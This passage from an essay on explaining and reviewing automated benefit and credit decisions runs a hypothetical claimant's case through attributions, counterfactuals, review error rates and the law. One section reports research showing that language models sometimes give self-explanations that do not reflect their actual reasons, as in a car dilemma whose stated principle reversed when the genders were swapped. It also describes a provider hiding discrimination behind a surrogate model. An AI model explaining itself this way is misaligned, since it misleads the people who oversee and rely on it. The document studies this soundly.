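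It also chooses the model. In one of their tests, two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes but could have quite different SHAP explanations even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, SHAP explanations of a model that detected breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels, so a reader might not have noticed that the second model had learned nothing.

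They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but Ana can't query the model. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* still entitles people like her to an account of how the system used their data. Agencies also aren't always adversaries, since many officials would rather find a mistake themselves than have a tribunal find it.

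An agency can limit its own discretion by fixing the method, settings and reference data before it sees any claims, and publishing them. This would prevent it from picking a convenient explanation for each refusal, though it could still choose a combination that suits it overall.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

An agency might instead have a language model read Ana's file, recommend a result and give its reasons. The reasons would look like a caseworker's, and officials may trust them more than a table of contributions. But a language model produces its explanation as it produces any other text, one likely word after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the calculations behind the recommendation. An explanation written after the recommendation can't have contributed to it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the written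 steps may affect the result, but so may details of the file that the steps never mention.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful written reasoning even on standard test questions, without the planted hints that many earlier experiments had used. Models designed to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely. According to a review of earlier measurements in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also depends on the task, so a good result on exam questions is little help in judging a model that reads benefit claims.

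Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, with other language models standing in for the people. A model read a short description of a person, predicted something such as heart disease or income, and explained its answer. A second model then guessed what the first would answer about a similar person from the same data, who differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the explanations as

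(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score would be 10/30, meaning the explanation removed a third of the errors.

Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. They also worked better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. The researchers take this as a sign that language models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

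But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models that read them guessed wrong. The rate was around 6% to 9% for the leading models in the study. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

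Misleading explanations were not usually linked to race or sex. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation. The researchers think the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudice. That would still be a problem for a benefits agency, because its explanations need to get those facts right. If a similar rate held for real claims, an agency that sent 100,000 such explanations a year would send thousands of misleading ones. However, the descriptions in the study were only a few sentences long, and results for full case files could be better or worse.

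### Why developers still use these methods

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on posts it hadn't seen. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure didn't reveal that the model had learned a quirk of this dataset and would have failed on posts from elsewhere.

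Bordt and colleagues, who are among the harshest critics of post-hoc explanations, accept this use. A developer can treat an attribution as a clue and check it. If the fraud model's developers saw earnings gaps dominate thousands of attributions, they might open 50 of the files and find back pay in them. If the clue was wrong, they would lose an afternoon. Ana can't check a clue this way, and she has only a month to appeal.

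### Tests to run before sending an explanation

An organisation can catch many of these failures by running tests on its own model. It should run the tests on a sample of past cases before adopting an explanation method, and again on individual cases where a refusal would do serious harm.

To test stability, the agency reruns the explanation with different random samples and compares the top reasons. Hwang and colleagues used five runs and found that the usual measure of numerical distance could make explanations look stable even when the leading reason changed. The agency should therefore compare the lists that people will read. In one of their tests, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one processor, or roughly ten seconds a case, so five runs for one refusal would take under a minute. The agency should also try other defensible reference groups and, if it sorts ages or incomes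 into bands, different bands. If a reason disappears in some runs, the letter shouldn't give it as the main reason.

To test agreement, the agency explains the same score with a second method, using the same inputs and reference data as far as possible. Krishna and colleagues provide simple measures, such as the share of top reasons that two lists have in common and whether each reason pushes the score in the same direction. The agency needs to compare these figures with what chance would produce. For example, Ana's attribution table has only four inputs, so any two lists of the top three must share at least two, and an overlap of two-thirds is no evidence that the methods agree.

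Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, because two methods can share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often.

The most informative test is whether the explanation predicts what the model does when the inputs change. A reader of Ana's table would expect her score to fall from 0.82 to about 0.44 without the earnings gap. To check this, the agency can make the March record match her form and run the model again. If the new score is 0.78, the explanation is misleading, even if it is stable. The agency should also change an input that has little weight in the explanation and confirm that the score barely moves.

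For a whole system, the agency can adapt the test that Mayne and colleagues used. The agency gives staff pairs of similar past claims, tells them the model's result for one claim in each pair, and asks them to guess the result for the other, with and without the explanation. Real claims are better than invented ones because a model like those of Slack and colleagues behaves well only on cases that look artificial. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test in which both people and language models guess. People are the better choice if people will read the explanations.

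None of these tests has a standard pass mark, so the agency should set its own before it sees the results. If an explanation fails, the agency can replace it with something it has checked directly, such as the score the model gives Ana's claim when the March figure is 900 euros.

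## What an affected person can do with an explanation

An explanation can pass all of those tests and still be useless to the person who receives it. Ana Ruiz might want to check that the agency has her facts right, contest the refusal, or get a better result next time. To check the facts or contest the refusal, she needs the records and the rule behind the refusal, and no explanation of the model contains that rule. Counterfactual explanations are more useful for getting a better result next time, but their advice often fails when people try to follow it.

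### Checking the facts

To find a mistake in her file, Ana needs the figure the agency used, the period it covers and where it came from. Her attribution table has a line for the difference between her form and the tax record, with +0.38 beside it. That line identifies the right subject but doesn't give the amount on her form or in the tax record, so she would have to request her records to learn about the 2,700 euros. A counterfactual explanation can help her less, because it covers only the inputs it changes. If it mentions only her changes of address, it gives her no reason to check her earnings.

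Printing the person's own data solves part of this problem. In the credit study by State and colleagues, the legal experts saw the customer's data next to each explanation of an individual decision. One expert wrote that with counterfactual examples the consumer "is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly". But this check requires only the data, which a bank could print without explaining its model.

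Ana's data would pass this check because both earnings figures are accurate. She also needs to see that the agency treated the March payment as one month's wages.

### Contesting the decision

A person can dispute the facts, the rule, the way an official applied the rule, or the use of a model at all. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. The factors and their weights came up in 28 answers, and the use of AI in 10. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that people therefore need to know why a system was built and deployed, as well as have an explanation of its output.

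Ana's attribution does little to help her challenge the refusal itself, but she can use it to object that the agency counted her house moves against her.

Counterfactual explanations can hide grounds for challenging a decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare them with the principal reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit. One method in the official commentary identifies an applicant's greatest weaknesses by picking the factors on which she scored furthest below people who only just qualified. A counterfactual explanation might instead suggest a small change in her debts, and she would believe that the result had been under her control even if it had depended mostly on her race.

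A small majority of the legal experts thought counterfactual examples were suitable for contesting a decision under the GDPR, and they were evenly split on SHAP attributions. They generally considered both inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Only six experts rated the counterfactual examples and eight rated the attributions, so these results could easily have been different.

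The experts also gave nearly the same answers for a customer the model had correctly rated a bad risk and for one it had wrongly rated a bad risk. That is discouraging, since a useful explanation should help the wrongly rated customer more. One expert remarked that people "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". They can file an appeal, but they will find it hard to know what evidence to send.

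### Changing the result next time

Advice on how to get a different result assumes that a person can change one input while the other inputs and the model stay the same. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly income and 3 points for every year in the current job, and approves loans at 60 points. It refuses an applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month and has been in his job for four years, and tells him he would have qualified with an income of 2,400 euros.

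| What happens | Monthly income | Years in job | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He applies | €2,000 | 4 | 40 + 12 = 52 | Refused |
| His income rises and nothing else changes | €2,400 | 4 | 48 + 12 = 60 | Approved |
| He moves to a better-paid job | €2,500 | 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 | Refused |
| He waits a year and gets a smaller raise | €2,300 | 5 | 46 + 15 = 61 | Approved |
| He waits a year and reaches the target, but the lender has updated its model | €2,400 | 5 | 36 + 20 = 56 | Refused |

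Suppose a lender tells an applicant what income he needs, and he takes a new job that pays more than that. He ends up with fewer points than he started with, because the lender also counts years in the job. Nobody told him this, so he didn't know that changing jobs would lose him points. Barocas and colleagues use a similar example to show that advice can fail because of what it leaves out.

The last row shows how retraining can leave an applicant short of the threshold even after he follows the lender's advice. After a recession, the lender rebuilds its model on newer loans, and the new model gives 1.5 points per 100 euros of income and 4 points per year in the job. The applicant has done what the lender advised and has an extra year in his job. He would have had 63 points under the old model, but he has 56 under the new one and would need to earn about 2,670 euros a month to qualify.

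Lenders routinely retrain their models, and may have to when many borrowers follow earlier advice on how to qualify, because this changes the pattern in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposes that the law treat such advice as a promise, so that an applicant who meets the stated target gets the loan whatever the current model's result. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would have to lend to some people it now considers bad risks. A promise that expires, perhaps after a year, would divide that risk more evenly.

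Some advice is impossible to follow, since Ana can't undo a house move. Other advice is much harder for one person to follow than for another. Advice to earn more is poor for someone who would need six months of exhausting work to get a raise and would qualify anyway after six more months in the same job, but good for someone who needs credit now and already has a better-paid job offer. Following advice can also harm applicants in other ways, for example if they stay in a job with poor health insurance to build up years of service.

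An applicant who makes steady progress may not keep improving their chances. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that gives higher scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so an applicant who waits to build up experience loses the benefit at five years. Loans also come with different interest rates, so a lender giving advice must choose which rate to help the applicant qualify for, and it may choose the one that is most profitable for itself.

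To give better advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which most people would rather not tell a bank. Barocas and colleagues suggest a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers have. They also suggest studying what refused applicants did before they later succeeded. The second idea is more practical, because the lender already holds some of the records and the advice would be based on changes that people actually made.

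The wording of advice matters too. *LEx* (Singh, Cheong and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which people found explanations condescending and impolite if they told them to find a better-paid job. They minded less when the explanation only said that a higher income would have been enough. On some other matters, such as how many credit cards to hold, they preferred direct instructions.

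### Why one person can't verify an explanation

All these uses assume that the explanation is true. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. Someone told that she was turned away for wearing white shoes can check that her shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

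A company can do the same with a model:

1. It decides the case with a model that uses a forbidden input, such as sex.
2. It builds a second model that ignores sex but gives the same result for this one person.
3. It sends her an accurate explanation of the second model.

The second model is easy to find. If the result can only be yes or no, half of all possible models that ignore sex will agree with the real one about any single person. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the substitution from one decision and one explanation.

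Two cases can be enough to show that a stated reason wasn't the real one. If a club turns someone away for wearing white shoes but admits somebody else in white shoes, the shoes weren't the real reason. For a model, the equivalent is two people who match on every permitted input but get different results. In practice, the company could reply that they differed on a permitted input it hadn't listed, so short explanations make this test harder to apply.

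Pairs of applications that reveal discrimination can also be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. They then replaced these inputs in real customer profiles with those of other customers. Replacing all four changed the result in 4.25% of tests, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of catching the discrimination when all four are replaced, and 2,555 when only sex and marital status are. A simple calculation from the average rates gives about 107 and 1,700, which is still far more than one applicant could manage. A company can also block anyone who sends it hundreds of invented applications.

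An advice centre that collects refusal letters from many claimants has a better chance than a single claimant of finding unequal treatment, since it can look for people with the same stated reason and different results. An auditor with access to the model can take 10,000 real claims, change only the claimant's sex, and run them all again in an afternoon. She must make sure that she is testing the model the agency actually uses. If she finds no pairs of claims that differ only in sex and get different results, she has shown only that such pairs are rare.

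Ana can compare the March figure with her payslip and look up the income rule without any of this. If the agency's stated grounds are wrong, she can prove it regardless of what the model did. But she still can't tell whether the agency would have examined her earnings so closely if she hadn't moved house.

### What people say makes a refusal fair

After asking questions about contesting decisions, Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, an invented applicant whose loan a bank had refused. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the result, whether an employee checked cases in which the model had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal. Participants then rated how fair they found the procedure and the information Kim received.

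Explanations improved ratings of the information, and the chance to appeal improved ratings of the procedure. The employee's involvement had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no effect. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness much more strongly than ratings of the information did. Even with an appeal, people thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if a different person would look at the case again.

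A later experiment found more support for involving people. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then asked 223 participants about a city that uses a system to detect illegal rentals. Participants thought a person working with the system was more able and better intentioned than the system alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also tended to find the process fairer. The two results may differ because the bank employee saw only doubtful cases, or because people expect more human judgement from a city than from a lender.

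The largest of these experiments tested refusal letters from public authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany refusals of a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. Half saw letters from an official and half saw automated ones. The table gives the rise in perceived fairness, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason:

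| Reason in the letter | Official decided | System decided |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the reason in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons also reduced the advantage of human decisions from roughly half a point or more to about 0.2 points. Counterfactuals did about as well as ordinary reasons overall, but clearly worse in the daycare case. There, a mother who wanted daycare within walking distance learned from the counterfactual letter that she could have had a place further away. People may have disliked advice that defeated the purpose of her application.

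These ratings are a poor guide to whether a letter helps someone challenge a decision. A sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer, even though it gives the reader nothing to check or contest. An agency that chose its letters by satisfaction scores could end up with polite letters that lead to few successful appeals. Asking people to find a mistake or write an appeal would be a better test, but none of the experiments did this.

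### Three letters to the same claimant

Ana's agency could have sent her the attribution:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. These factors raised your fraud score: the earnings on your form differ from those in your tax record (+0.38), you changed address twice in a year (+0.21), and you share a bank account with another claimant (+0.14).

From this letter, Ana can suspect a problem with her earnings, but she doesn't know which month's earnings to check. She has a month to appeal and may well spend it on tenancy agreements and bank statements, because she can't tell that neither matters under the benefit rules. The letter does show that the agency counts house moves against people, which would interest an advice centre with fifty similar letters.

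A counterfactual explanation would be shorter:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. Our system would not have flagged your claim if you had not changed address in the past year.

At best, this would help Ana avoid a flag next year. If the agency had written that the system would not have flagged her had the March figure been 900 euros, she would have checked her payslip right away. Both sentences can be true of the same model, so her chances of a successful appeal depend on which one the agency picks. Her appeal also depends on whether the agency counts wages when she earns them or when her employer pays them, and she can't learn that from either sentence.

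A statement of reasons would give her the rule as well:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit because the limit is 1,200 euros a month and we have counted your earnings for March as 2,700 euros, the figure we got from the tax office. Your form gives 900 euros. We count wages in the month you earned them, so if the March payment included wages for other months, you can send us your payslip or a letter from your employer and we will look at your claim again. You can also appeal to the tribunal within one month of this letter, whether or not you write to us first. A computer model flagged your claim as possible fraud, and an official confirmed the refusal. You can ask us which information the model used.

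Ana can answer this letter the same day. The letter would also help a claimant who really did earn 2,700 euros in March. She would see that an appeal was hopeless and that she could claim again once her pay fell below the limit. Her plans would depend on the benefit rules, which usually change less often than a fraud model.

This letter takes more work because an official has to find the disputed figure and connect it to the rule, and he might notice the back pay while doing so. The letter also leaves out the house moves unless Ana asks about them. Where the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling applies, the agency would owe her an account of how the model used her data, so it could enclose one that has passed its stability tests.

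### Whether detail helps people cheat

Agencies often object that detailed explanations teach people to game the system. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as one example of the gap between an input and the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A lender that asks for a higher income expects people to earn more, but some will find another way to raise the number on the form. The risk therefore depends on how easily someone can change the input without changing the behaviour.

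The risk that an explanation helps people evade the fraud model depends on which input it reveals. A claimant who learns that the agency compares her form with the tax record can avoid a mismatch by reporting her pay correctly, which is what the agency wants. If she learns that a shared bank account adds 0.14 to her score, she can open another account and carry on as before. An organised group that also knew the 0.70 threshold could work out how much it could do without reaching it.

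The objection is also stronger against tools that let people try out many changes than against a single counterfactual. One counterfactual reveals little about a model, but many can reveal enough to reconstruct it. Such a tool would help applicants compare several ways to qualify, but the more useful it is to them, the more of the model it exposes. An agency could offer one for its eligibility rules, which are public anyway, but not for its fraud model.

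Le Merrer and Trédan note that an outsider can't tell whether a provider is hiding an input to prevent gaming or to conceal discrimination. An agency with a good reason to keep its weights from claimants should still give them to an auditor, who isn't claiming benefits and so can't use them to game the system.

The objection has little force against the third letter, which contains Ana's own earnings, a published rule and the fact that the agency checks tax records. Knowing about those checks might deter a dishonest claimant. To exploit the letter, somebody would have to forge a payslip, and the agency can phone the employer to verify it.

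## When adding a reviewer reduces errors

The usual argument for human review is that a reviewer can correct a model's errors before they affect anyone. If Ana Ruiz's reviewer had noticed the back pay before the agency wrote to her, she would not have needed a better refusal letter. But a reviewer can also change a correct output to a wrong one, and has more chances to do so when the model is good, because most of its outputs are correct. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they make wrong.

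### The error rate after review

Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Reviewers miss a share 1 − c of the model's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). They also overturn a share f of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. So

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, meaning that reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. Suppose they catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. For 10,000 decisions:

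| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

These reviewers remove as many errors as they add when the model is wrong about 4.8% of the time. They help slightly if the model's error rate is 5%, but if the agency replaces it with a model whose error rate is 1%, the same officials, working in the same way, will add more errors than they remove. Similarly, in the hotel review experiment that Buijsman cites, people who were free to overrule the model made far more mistakes than it made alone.

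Review also takes time. In the 5% row, officials check 10,000 decisions to remove ten errors. At ten minutes a decision, that is about 167 hours of work for each error removed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads financial documents, includes the cost in a rule for single items. Review is worthwhile if

q < 1 − r − k/L

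where q is the probability that the output is correct, r the chance that the result is still wrong after review, k the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. If a review costs 10 euros, an error costs 1,000 euros and r is 4%, the agency should review outputs that are less than 95% likely to be correct. If an error costs only 50 euros, the cut-off drops to 76%. A single confidence threshold for every kind of decision is therefore a mistake. The agency also has to estimate r for the cases it would actually send to reviewers, because among outputs that are nearly always correct, most of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers introduce.

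### Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

A wrongful refusal can leave someone without her home, while a wrongful grant costs the agency some money. Suppose the agency considers one wrongful refusal as bad as five wrongful grants. Its model decides 10,000 claims and gets 1% of them wrong. It refuses 1,040 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and grants 8,960, 60 of them wrongly. The reviewers are the same as before.

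| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 60 | 100 | 260 |
| Review of every decision | 202 | 56 | 258 | 1,066 |
| Review of refusals only | 24 | 80 | 104 | 200 |

Weighting the errors makes review of every decision look even worse, because reviewers turn 178 correct grants into refusals. Reviewing only refusals adds four errors overall, but it saves 16 people from a wrongful refusal in exchange for 20 undeserved payments. With these figures, it is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful grant. In general, the condition is

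w × e × c > (1 − e) × f

where w is the weight on a wrongful refusal and e is now the error rate among refusals.

Ana's agency already works this way, since only flagged claims reach the reviewer. The calculation assumes that officials are as likely to overturn a correct grant as a correct refusal, which an agency would need to check. The weight is also a moral judgement that differs between decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that if a judge reverses a correct decision to detain a defendant, the defendant may commit a serious violent crime.

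### Spotting an error and being ready to override

Catch rates and false override rates tend to rise and fall together, because an official who overrides more often will correct more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. To judge how well an official reviews, the agency has to separate his ability to recognise errors from his willingness to act on a suspicion.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyze human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Each file gives the reviewer some impression of how likely the output is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. His response bias is his tendency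 to report an error given the same evidence, which depends on how suspicious an output must look before he overrides it.

In the standard version of the theory, both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overrides 2% of correct outputs then has a d′ of about 1.8. If he keeps that sensitivity but changes his threshold, his results for 10,000 decisions change as follows:

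| How readily he overrides | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors if the model makes 500 | Errors if the model makes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 62% | 6.7% | 827 | 701 |
| As in the example | 40% | 2% | 490 | 258 |
| Reluctantly | 24% | 0.6% | 437 | 135 |
| Almost never | 5% | 0.03% | 478 | 98 |

When the model makes 500 errors, the reviewer does better by overriding less often. When it makes 100, he removes only two even with a nearly ideal threshold, so telling him to be more careful or more sceptical can't make his review worth the time. The right threshold depends on how likely an error is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) adjusts the threshold in the same way for someone aided by a classifier, using the updated probability after the person sees the classifier's output.

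Working arrangements can unintentionally move a reviewer's threshold for disagreeing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have a tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which was meant to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Because disagreeing brings extra work and an investigation, referees will probably want stronger evidence before they disagree, and they will have only five minutes to find it.

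According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), the design of a decision aid can change people's threshold while their overall performance looks the same, so accuracy figures may not reveal the shift. People using a hypothesis-driven aid, which helps them weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, had a threshold close to that of people with no AI.

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which people dispute for some decisions. Langer and colleagues note that an agency must choose a standard of fairness before it can say whether a reviewer detects unfair outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an employer's reviewers would be bound by the standard that the supplier of a hiring system had set for itself, such as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. Until someone settles that question, nobody can say whether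 a reviewer who departed from the system's output made a mistake.

### Information the model lacks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for noticing a problem: the information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. Suppose the tax record shows no pay for Ana in January or February and 2,700 euros in March. Her reviewer's screen shows only the score and three contributions, so the empty months aren't available to him. If the agency added the full record, he could still miss them among sixty other fields. If he saw them, he would have to know that late wages produce this pattern and that the rules count pay in the month someone earned it.

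A reviewer helps most by bringing information the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has to outperform it at the task it was built for, and Huq argues that machines will often make fewer mistakes on tasks that both humans and machines can perform. But a reviewer who sees Ana's payslip has information the model couldn't use, because the payslip wasn't in the file.

Huq discusses a real case much like hers, described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one official made the effort to look into it. Huq accepts that people like her hold facts the system needs. He objects that dishonest claimants will also offer information, and that officials have no easy way to tell them from honest ones.

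The objection is right about the cost, but a more thorough review can still reduce the weighted total of errors. Suppose the agency phones all 1,040 people it is about to refuse. The catch rate doubles to 80%, but some dishonest claimants persuade the reviewers, and the false override rate rises from 2% to 5%. Eight people are still wrongly refused, and 110 are wrongly granted. That makes 118 errors, more than with no review, but the weighted total falls from 200, when reviewers worked from the file alone, to 150.

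Those calls need staff, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If a proper look at a fraud flag takes 20 minutes, Ana's reviewer needs more than 13 hours for his forty flags. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, he has about 11 minutes for each. When a caseload exceeds this limit, more errors go undetected, but the agency's records may look reassuring because it learns only about the errors that reviewers catch.

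### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some people want a human decision even if it is no more accurate. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with Plato's comparison of two doctors. One prescribes for slaves without listening to them or explaining anything. The other treats free people, discusses the illness with them and gives no treatment until they consent. The second doctor shows respect, but he also learns from his patients, so it is hard to say how much of his appeal would remain if his treatment were no better.

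In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgement can provide it, but acknowledges that it can conflict with consistency and that some people may get more human judgement than others. Huq gives an example of the conflict with consistency. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Some of this increase could reflect real differences between offenders rather than more mistakes, though Huq doubts it.

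Huq also questions whether statistical decisions wrong anyone. Governments require everyone to wear seat belts because of facts about the whole population, and good human judgement relies on generalisations too. He thinks the objection has more force when the state makes a finding about the past to hold someone responsible. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, might believe the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend in the room believes it because she is looking at the screen. If the screen were red, her belief would change but the owner's would not.

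A fraud score resembles the owner's belief. Ana's score would be 0.82 whether she had lied or her employer had paid her late, but her payslip depends on which happened. Huq plays down this difference because he thinks it matters mainly for deterrence, which is the state's concern, and because most government models make predictions. But flagging someone for fraud accuses her of something she has already done, and she has her own interest in not being called dishonest on evidence that would look the same if she were innocent. Protecting that interest requires obtaining evidence about her, though a human doesn't strictly have to do it.

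Few of these writers defend a general right to a human decision. Huq considers accuracy, participation, reason-giving, individual treatment and wider effects on society as grounds for the right, and concludes that none of them justifies it. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, and adds that people who claim welfare might feel less stigma when dealing with a machine. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version "has failed on all counts" and wants the law to find other ways to support human agency. On the other side, Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that machines should decide because people decide badly, which they call the "Awful Human Argument". They reply that algorithms change the nature of the decision, so comparing error rates is incomplete.

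Mercy is a weaker basis for a right than it first appears. Tasioulas reports that Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, fears automated judges would escape democratic accountability, apply rules rigidly even when this causes injustice, and ignore pleas for leniency. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether officials should bend rules at all, and Kant called equity, which means adjusting a rule to avoid injustice in a particular case, "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Huq objects on more practical grounds that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right. An agency can still decide to allow exceptions, for instance for a claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital. It then needs an official with the power to make them, but that official needs to see only the people who ask for one.

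### Blame without control

The remaining reason is that someone should answer for the decision, but the agency may pick someone who couldn't have prevented the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

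Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for those mistakes.

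Ana's reviewer is in a similar position. His name is on the refusal, but other people chose the threshold, the caseload and what appears on his screen. The EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system. If the agency wants someone to answer for refusals like Ana's, the obvious candidate is the manager who set those conditions and can change them. That manager can be accountable without approving individual claims, so accountability alone is not a reason to review every case.

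### Every case, some cases or only on appeal

Where the law leaves the choice open, an agency should require review of every case of a given kind only if reviewers would improve the weighted result and have enough time to review properly. In practice, they need facts the model lacks. The argument for review is strongest when the harm would occur before an appeal could prevent it, or when the decision accuses someone of wrongdoing. Fraud refusals meet both conditions, and there are usually far fewer of them than grants. If reviewers have neither new facts nor enough time, the agency would do better to spend the money on improving the model or gathering evidence.

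Reviewing some cases makes sense when errors are concentrated and the agency can tell where. For example, it might send reviewers every refusal in which a large payment follows months without pay. The model's own uncertainty is a less reliable guide. Huq considers allowing appeals only for people just over the threshold, but doubts that this would reduce errors. Ana would have had no appeal if the agency had set the cutoff for appeals at 0.75, because her score could not reflect the information the model lacked.

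For the same reason, reviewers should look at some cases that nobody has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the US food benefit. Assuming reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when they reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 did when they also carried out ordinary reviews. Better detection didn't close the gap completely, because the AI still couldn't detect some kinds of error.

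Reviewing decisions only when people appeal works well if the decisions are rarely wrong and easy to reverse, and if people can understand a refusal and manage without the money while they wait. It uses reviewers' time efficiently because people with good evidence have more reason to appeal. Suppose half of the 40 people wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the 1,000 rightly refused. Reviewers then see 70 cases, of which 29% are wrong, compared with 4% of all refusals. If they catch 80% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the correct refusals, they correct 16 decisions and introduce two or three new errors.

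But 24 people would still be wrongly refused, including 20 who would never have appealed. If the agency phoned everyone first, eight people would be wrongly refused. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. If he is right, relying on appeals alone would leave the most errors among the people least able to cope with them.

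## Whether reviewers catch model errors in experiments

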